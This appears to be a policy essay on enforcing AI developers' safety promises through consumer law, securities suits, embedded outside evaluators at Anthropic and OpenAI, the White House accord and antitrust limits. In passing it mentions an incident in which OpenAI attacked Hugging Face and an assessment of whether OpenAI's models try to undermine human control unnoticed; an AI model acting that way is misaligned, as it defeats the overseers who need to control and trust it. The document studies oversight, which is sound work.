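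To prove deception, the FTC would have to show that a developer's statement or omission was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC could also call a practice unfair without pointing to any statement. It would then have to show that the practice caused or was likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid, and that the benefits did not outweigh the harm.

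The FTC has used the law on deception to enforce voluntary promises before. In 2011, it accused Facebook of breaking its promises about users' privacy, and the company accepted an order to improve. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over claims that it had violated that order. A developer that misleads people about safety could face similar treatment, but the process can be slow. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, so Facebook's penalty came eight years after the original complaint.

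An inquiry into the whole industry would at least answer OpenAI's objection that regulators are singling it out. The inquiry's progress depends partly on politics, since the president appoints the FTC's commissioners. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that President Trump has opposed slowing AI development and signed an order aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety. State attorneys general have their own authority, and many are elected. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition of them that argued OpenAI's conduct in the Hugging Face incident may have violated state and federal law.

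### What investors would have to prove

Anthropic's stock market listing in November gave its new shareholders another way to challenge what it says about safety. US securities law gives them two main kinds of claim, which have quite different requirements.

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, people who bought shares covered by the registration statement can sue if it contained a materially false statement or left out something important enough to make it misleading. They generally don't have to show that the company knew about the error or omission. Under Rule 10b-5, which is broader, they can also sue over later statements, such as a blog post or an interview. But they must show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, that they relied on it, and that they lost money when the truth came out.

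Courts have treated safety promises differently depending on how specific they were. In 2017, a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard had deceived investors by publishing an ethics code that its chief executive then broke. The judges considered the code aspirational. By contrast, Massey Energy had praised its safety record to investors before an explosion at one of its coal mines killed 29 people in 2010. A judge let the investors' case proceed, and it later settled for $265 million.

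Dario Amodei's promise to take "as long as is necessary" to make Anthropic's systems safe is probably closer to the ethics code. A statement that Anthropic had completed a particular safety test would be closer to Massey's claims, because investors could prove it false. US law also protects some predictions that come with meaningful warnings, but that protection doesn't cover statements in an initial public offering. A developer therefore has good reason to describe many risks in its prospectus and leave out its promises.

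No court seems to have decided whether breaking an AI safety framework can support a claim of this kind. Investors would also struggle to recover money if the breach had been profitable. Suppose a developer falsely says that it completed a safety test, releases its model early and gains customers from a rival. If the share price doesn't fall when the truth emerges, investors have no loss that they can recover under Rule 10b-5. Jiang and colleagues found no significant fall in share prices when companies missed their emissions targets. If a model injured a member of the public, the shares might eventually fall, but any compensation from these claims would go to shareholders rather than to the injured person.

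## Independent evaluators inside Anthropic and the White House accord

Lawsuits by prosecutors and investors usually come after the damage, and each targets a single company. They do little to assure a developer that its rivals will keep to the same standards. In the second half of 2026, developers tried two arrangements that might have provided this assurance. Anthropic and OpenAI invited independent evaluators to work inside their offices, and six companies signed an accord at the White House.

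### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes their request that the US government support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means using AI systems to build more capable ones. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included senior executives. They asked for the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, not for an immediate slowdown.

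Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the competition dilemma between charities. This is probably why the employees appealed to a government, which could bind all the companies at once.

OpenAI's response committed it to very little. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz quotes the company's belief that the world may need to slow AI development "at some point in the future". The company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

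### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Dario Amodei proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Developers would let outside evaluators work inside their companies, the industry would coordinate the pace of progress, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to letting evaluators in. It could not coordinate the pace of progress without its rivals, and international cooperation was up to governments.

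A company can promise to host independent evaluators without waiting for its competitors, because it loses little by giving a few outsiders desks and laptops, unlike a developer that pauses alone. Evaluators could also make coordination easier later. Anthropic's remaining promise to pause depends partly on evidence about its competitors' safeguards, which evaluators working inside those companies could supply.

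On the same day, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic and promised evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies said that evaluators should control what they published. But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

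Anthropic had apparently softened its position by 8 October. It told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all the company's discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports.

### METR's placement at Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. It had worked with developers for years, but in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* it described its early tests as informal pilots and argued that evaluators needed formal commitments on access. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team access similar to that of its employees.

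Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may otherwise share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on alignment.

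Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow, predefined categories. METR may describe these redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, provided it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. METR said in a statement to Reuters, carried in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, that its report would openly describe the limits of its work.

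The right to comment on redactions matters because readers otherwise can't tell whether information was removed or was never there. If METR concludes that a risk is low but adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence, readers know they are taking much of that conclusion on trust.

Anthropic gives independent evaluators three tiers of access, and METR has the most. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge publicly. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

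Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. METR fits this description fairly well. METR's *Featured Research* states that it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to, and free use of, their models. In August, METR reported that it had raised funding commitments of about $71 million in six months.

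The terms for ending the placement are much less clear. CNA mentions no minimum period or notice requirement for Anthropic. Since no law requires the arrangement, Anthropic can presumably end it at any time, though it would face some awkward questions.

The team is also small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security executive Jacob Krell says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. If they could examine one in every 50 important decisions, they would have a 2% chance of finding a single breach. But if the company had made the same kind of breach 50 times, their chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A small team is therefore much more likely to detect repeated breaches than isolated ones,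 unless an employee tells it where to look.

### What METR has published since

METR published three documents about Anthropic between 15 October and 23 November, but apparently nothing yet from the placement itself. On 20 October, it published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August Risk Report. On 5 November, it published a review of another section and a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said work on the study began well before the embedding programme and was separate from it. The November documents still give an idea of how the two organisations handle sensitive findings.

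METR estimated that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, writing that, on her reading of the study and Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

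This could affect Anthropic's remaining duties to pause, because a doubling in the pace of AI progress can make a model "highly capable" under its policy. METR's central estimate is a doubling, but its range includes values clearly above and below that, and the policy may measure the change from a different starting point. Still, an outsider with access to internal data has publicly questioned a developer's judgement about its own threshold. METR had done so before, when its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

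Other researchers cannot check much of this work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and lists which important evidence they could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers go faster. McCandlish conceded that "we redacted a lot" and that this made the work harder to check, but thought it was the right decision.

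His reason is serious, because a detailed account of what speeds up AI research could make the race worse. Withholding that account also protects Anthropic's lead. METR's right to comment does not resolve the conflict between these motives, but it prevented the company from hiding how much it had removed.

### Whether OpenAI matched the pledge

On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four assessors. They have different tasks and different terms.

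| Assessor | What it will examine at OpenAI | Notable limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI pre-approves the staff they can talk to |
| Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models | Undesired behaviour during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
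| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards success | One run only; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce, a non-profit research lab | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

These are useful studies, but they don't provide the access Altman promised. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

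The restrictions on conversations may matter most. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. An employee who wants to report a broken promise is unlikely to want OpenAI involved. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can say publicly that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

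OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The company calls this a first phase and has agreed with Transluce to plan a broader assessment in early 2027, so it may still keep Altman's pledge.

Critics doubt that it will. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what assessors examine. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the assessors' own announcements support much of the article's account. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired also think the company is retreating. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that he had asked colleagues why OpenAI was bargaining over small improvements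 in access after Altman's promise, and that nobody had a good answer.

Mowshowitz also notes that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments. An evaluator could study model behaviour at OpenAI for months without learning whether the company had assigned the risk tiers it promised, or how much computing power it had given to safety research.

### The White House accord

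On 29 September, between Altman's pledge and OpenAI's announcement, President Trump and technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and give a board committee responsibility for safety.

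Internal controls should produce records that an auditor could compare with what the company did, and the committee could then order changes. But the accord is one page long and has no rules for how outside reviews should work. A company could satisfy it with lenient controls, an auditor it chose for being agreeable, and a committee that met twice a year.

Like the earlier government pledges, the accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It is less detailed than the White House commitments of 2023. In early October, according to Gizmodo, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". Clayton may ask the companies about their progress, but the accord gives him no penalty to impose on a company that has done nothing.

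The clearest steps under the accord so far are the evaluator programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's placement. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said its assessments supported its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds this claim plausible, but points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's much stronger pledge. A weak shared standard can therefore do some harm, because it gives a company an easier promise to be judged by.

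### Audits by invitation and audits by law

Anthropic has argued for compulsory checks. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the company supported Illinois's SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. In June 2026, Amodei said such laws were no longer enough. He called for qualified third parties to test models for dangers in four areas (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research). He also called for a government agency that could block a model, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

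When audits are voluntary, the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to invite an auditor. An audit law such as Illinois's SB 315 removes that choice. It can also impose the same burden on every large developer, which changes the competition dilemma because a company gains no advantage by refusing an audit that its rivals must accept.

A law also has to settle who counts as an auditor. California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, provides for a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. A register lets the public see who does this work and gives auditors a professional standing they could lose. It doesn't show that they are competent, and high entry requirements could leave only a few large consultancies on the list.

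Inviting evaluators in has some advantages over compulsory audits. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to speak freely to METR, whereas a company facing a compulsory audit may hand over only what the statute requires and route every question through its lawyers. Evaluators can also change their methods faster than legislators can change a law. And a compulsory audit accomplishes little if the auditor only checks whether a developer followed its own framework, as the chemical industry found with its certificates.

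The two approaches could be combined by attaching a sanction to an evaluator's finding. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in the autumn, would let the Commerce Department rely on an independent evaluator's assessment to ask a court to block a dangerous model with inadequate safeguards. But the bill would also override some state laws, and Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the bill's federal standard is too weak to justify this. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company would revise the draft to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators.

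### Who pays the evaluator and who can dismiss it

An experiment in India gives some idea of how much an auditor's incentives matter. Factories in the state of Gujarat had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, studied 473 plants. For some of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing how the auditors were paid.

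METR avoids the problem of fees by charging none, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. But evaluators still need access, which only the developer can give. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

METR and its partner Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigated OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face without payment. OpenAI had planned to give them two days on site, but the investigation took six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them, but acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

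Commercial evaluators may have further conflicts. Accenture has a business partnership with Anthropic, so a harsh report from Faculty could damage a relationship worth far more than the evaluation. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which counts in its favour, but the prospect of being bought by a company it assesses could still make an assessor less independent.

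Someone other than the managers being examined should therefore hold the power to dismiss an evaluator. OpenAI has gone part of the way. Transluce can take disputes to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the unredacted findings, but OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on requests for more access. Anthropic could go further by giving METR a fixed term and requiring the Long-Term Benefit Trust's consent to end it early. A central fund that paid evaluators and assigned them to companies would most closely resemble the Indian experiment.

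### Trusted examiners or wide disclosure

Anthropic argues for trusted examiners because some safety information would help criminals or competitors if published. It compares METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison makes METR's access look good, but bank examiners have legal authority. A bank can't make them leave, and their agency can order the bank to change. They also keep most of what they learn secret. METR, by contrast, can tell the public a good deal but can't order Anthropic to do anything.

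Even examiners with legal powers may act too slowly. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Few people outside the bank knew about them. If depositors had known, they might have withdrawn their money earlier, which could have forced the bank to reform or brought it down sooner.

Relying on a few examiners also means that nobody may catch their mistakes. METR's researchers had so much material in the Hugging Face case that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had significantly worse judgement than people. Thousands of outside researchers with the same transcripts might have found errors, but some might have learned how to repeat the attack. Examiners who hold several companies' secrets are also an attractive target. METR disclosed in August that attackers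 had stolen an access key for public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive.

Whether public disclosure or confidential examination works better depends on the promise. Disclosure would serve the public better for harmless facts that can be checked without secret access, such as whether a company has published its risk tiers or what percentage of a promised amount of computing power it has delivered. Reserving these facts for a small team of examiners would waste the team's time and leave the public more dependent on it. Examiners are more useful for the security of model weights, where the evidence itself could help a thief.

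### The missing parts of a mutual arrangement

The evaluator programmes and the accord contain only fragments of the shared standard, reciprocal inspection and informal sanctions in Brown's mutual model.

The companies agree that outsiders should examine them, but they have no shared standard precise enough to apply. Anthropic gives METR access close to an employee's, while OpenAI gives it access to one training run. Evaluators have done more than developers to define a standard. More than 200 researchers signed a public letter in September calling for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. Transluce will report its working conditions against AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. Developers could adopt AEF-1 together, which would at least make their programmes comparable.

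Reciprocal inspection is also missing. American nuclear operators send experienced people into one another's plants through INPO, but Anthropic's staff cannot inspect OpenAI, and Anthropic redacted METR's study to stop competitors from learning from it. An evaluator that works with both companies, as METR does, could tell each one whether the other had met an agreed standard without revealing secrets. If Anthropic had this evidence for all its competitors, it could no longer cite ignorance of their safeguards as a reason to carry on. But METR's assignment at OpenAI is too narrow for this, and a rule against working inside two companies at once would make it even harder.

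A member that defects faces very little penalty. OpenAI received some bad publicity for offering less than Altman had promised, but Anthropic did not withdraw METR's access in response. Doing so would have made little sense, because ending its own inspection would not have hurt OpenAI. To impose a serious penalty, the companies would need something that each valued and could lose, such as shared research on safeguards or, as with INPO, insurance that depended on passing inspection.

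### What antitrust law allows

The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A developer that invites METR or delays a model on its own makes no agreement with a competitor, so it runs little antitrust risk. Rivals can probably also share testing methods and adopt a common standard for evaluators, because courts weigh the benefits of such cooperation against any harm to competition. An agreement to stop training or delay releases is much riskier because it keeps products from customers, as a cartel does. Amodei's second step, coordination on pace, is therefore the hardest for companies to take by themselves.

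A concern for safety might not protect developers from antitrust law. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself could be unreasonable. Developers could argue that a short pause to finish a safeguard differs greatly from a permanent ban on bidding. They might be right, but a company's lawyers would hesitate to rely on that argument. Judges also have some reason to be suspicious, since large developers could use a safety agreement to keep out smaller rivals.

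The President's signature on the accord doesn't solve this problem either. In 1940, the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' defence that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme to raise prices. The companies could get immunity only through a procedure that Congress had authorised. Developers can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan, but a favourable answer wouldn't stop a state or a customer from suing.

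Companies are generally free to lobby the government together, even for a law that would limit competition between them. They could jointly ask Congress to permit a coordinated pause, or to require one from every developer under the same conditions. A required pause would raise few antitrust problems, because each company would be obeying a statute instead of making a deal with its rivals. It would also bind developers that had not signed any agreement.
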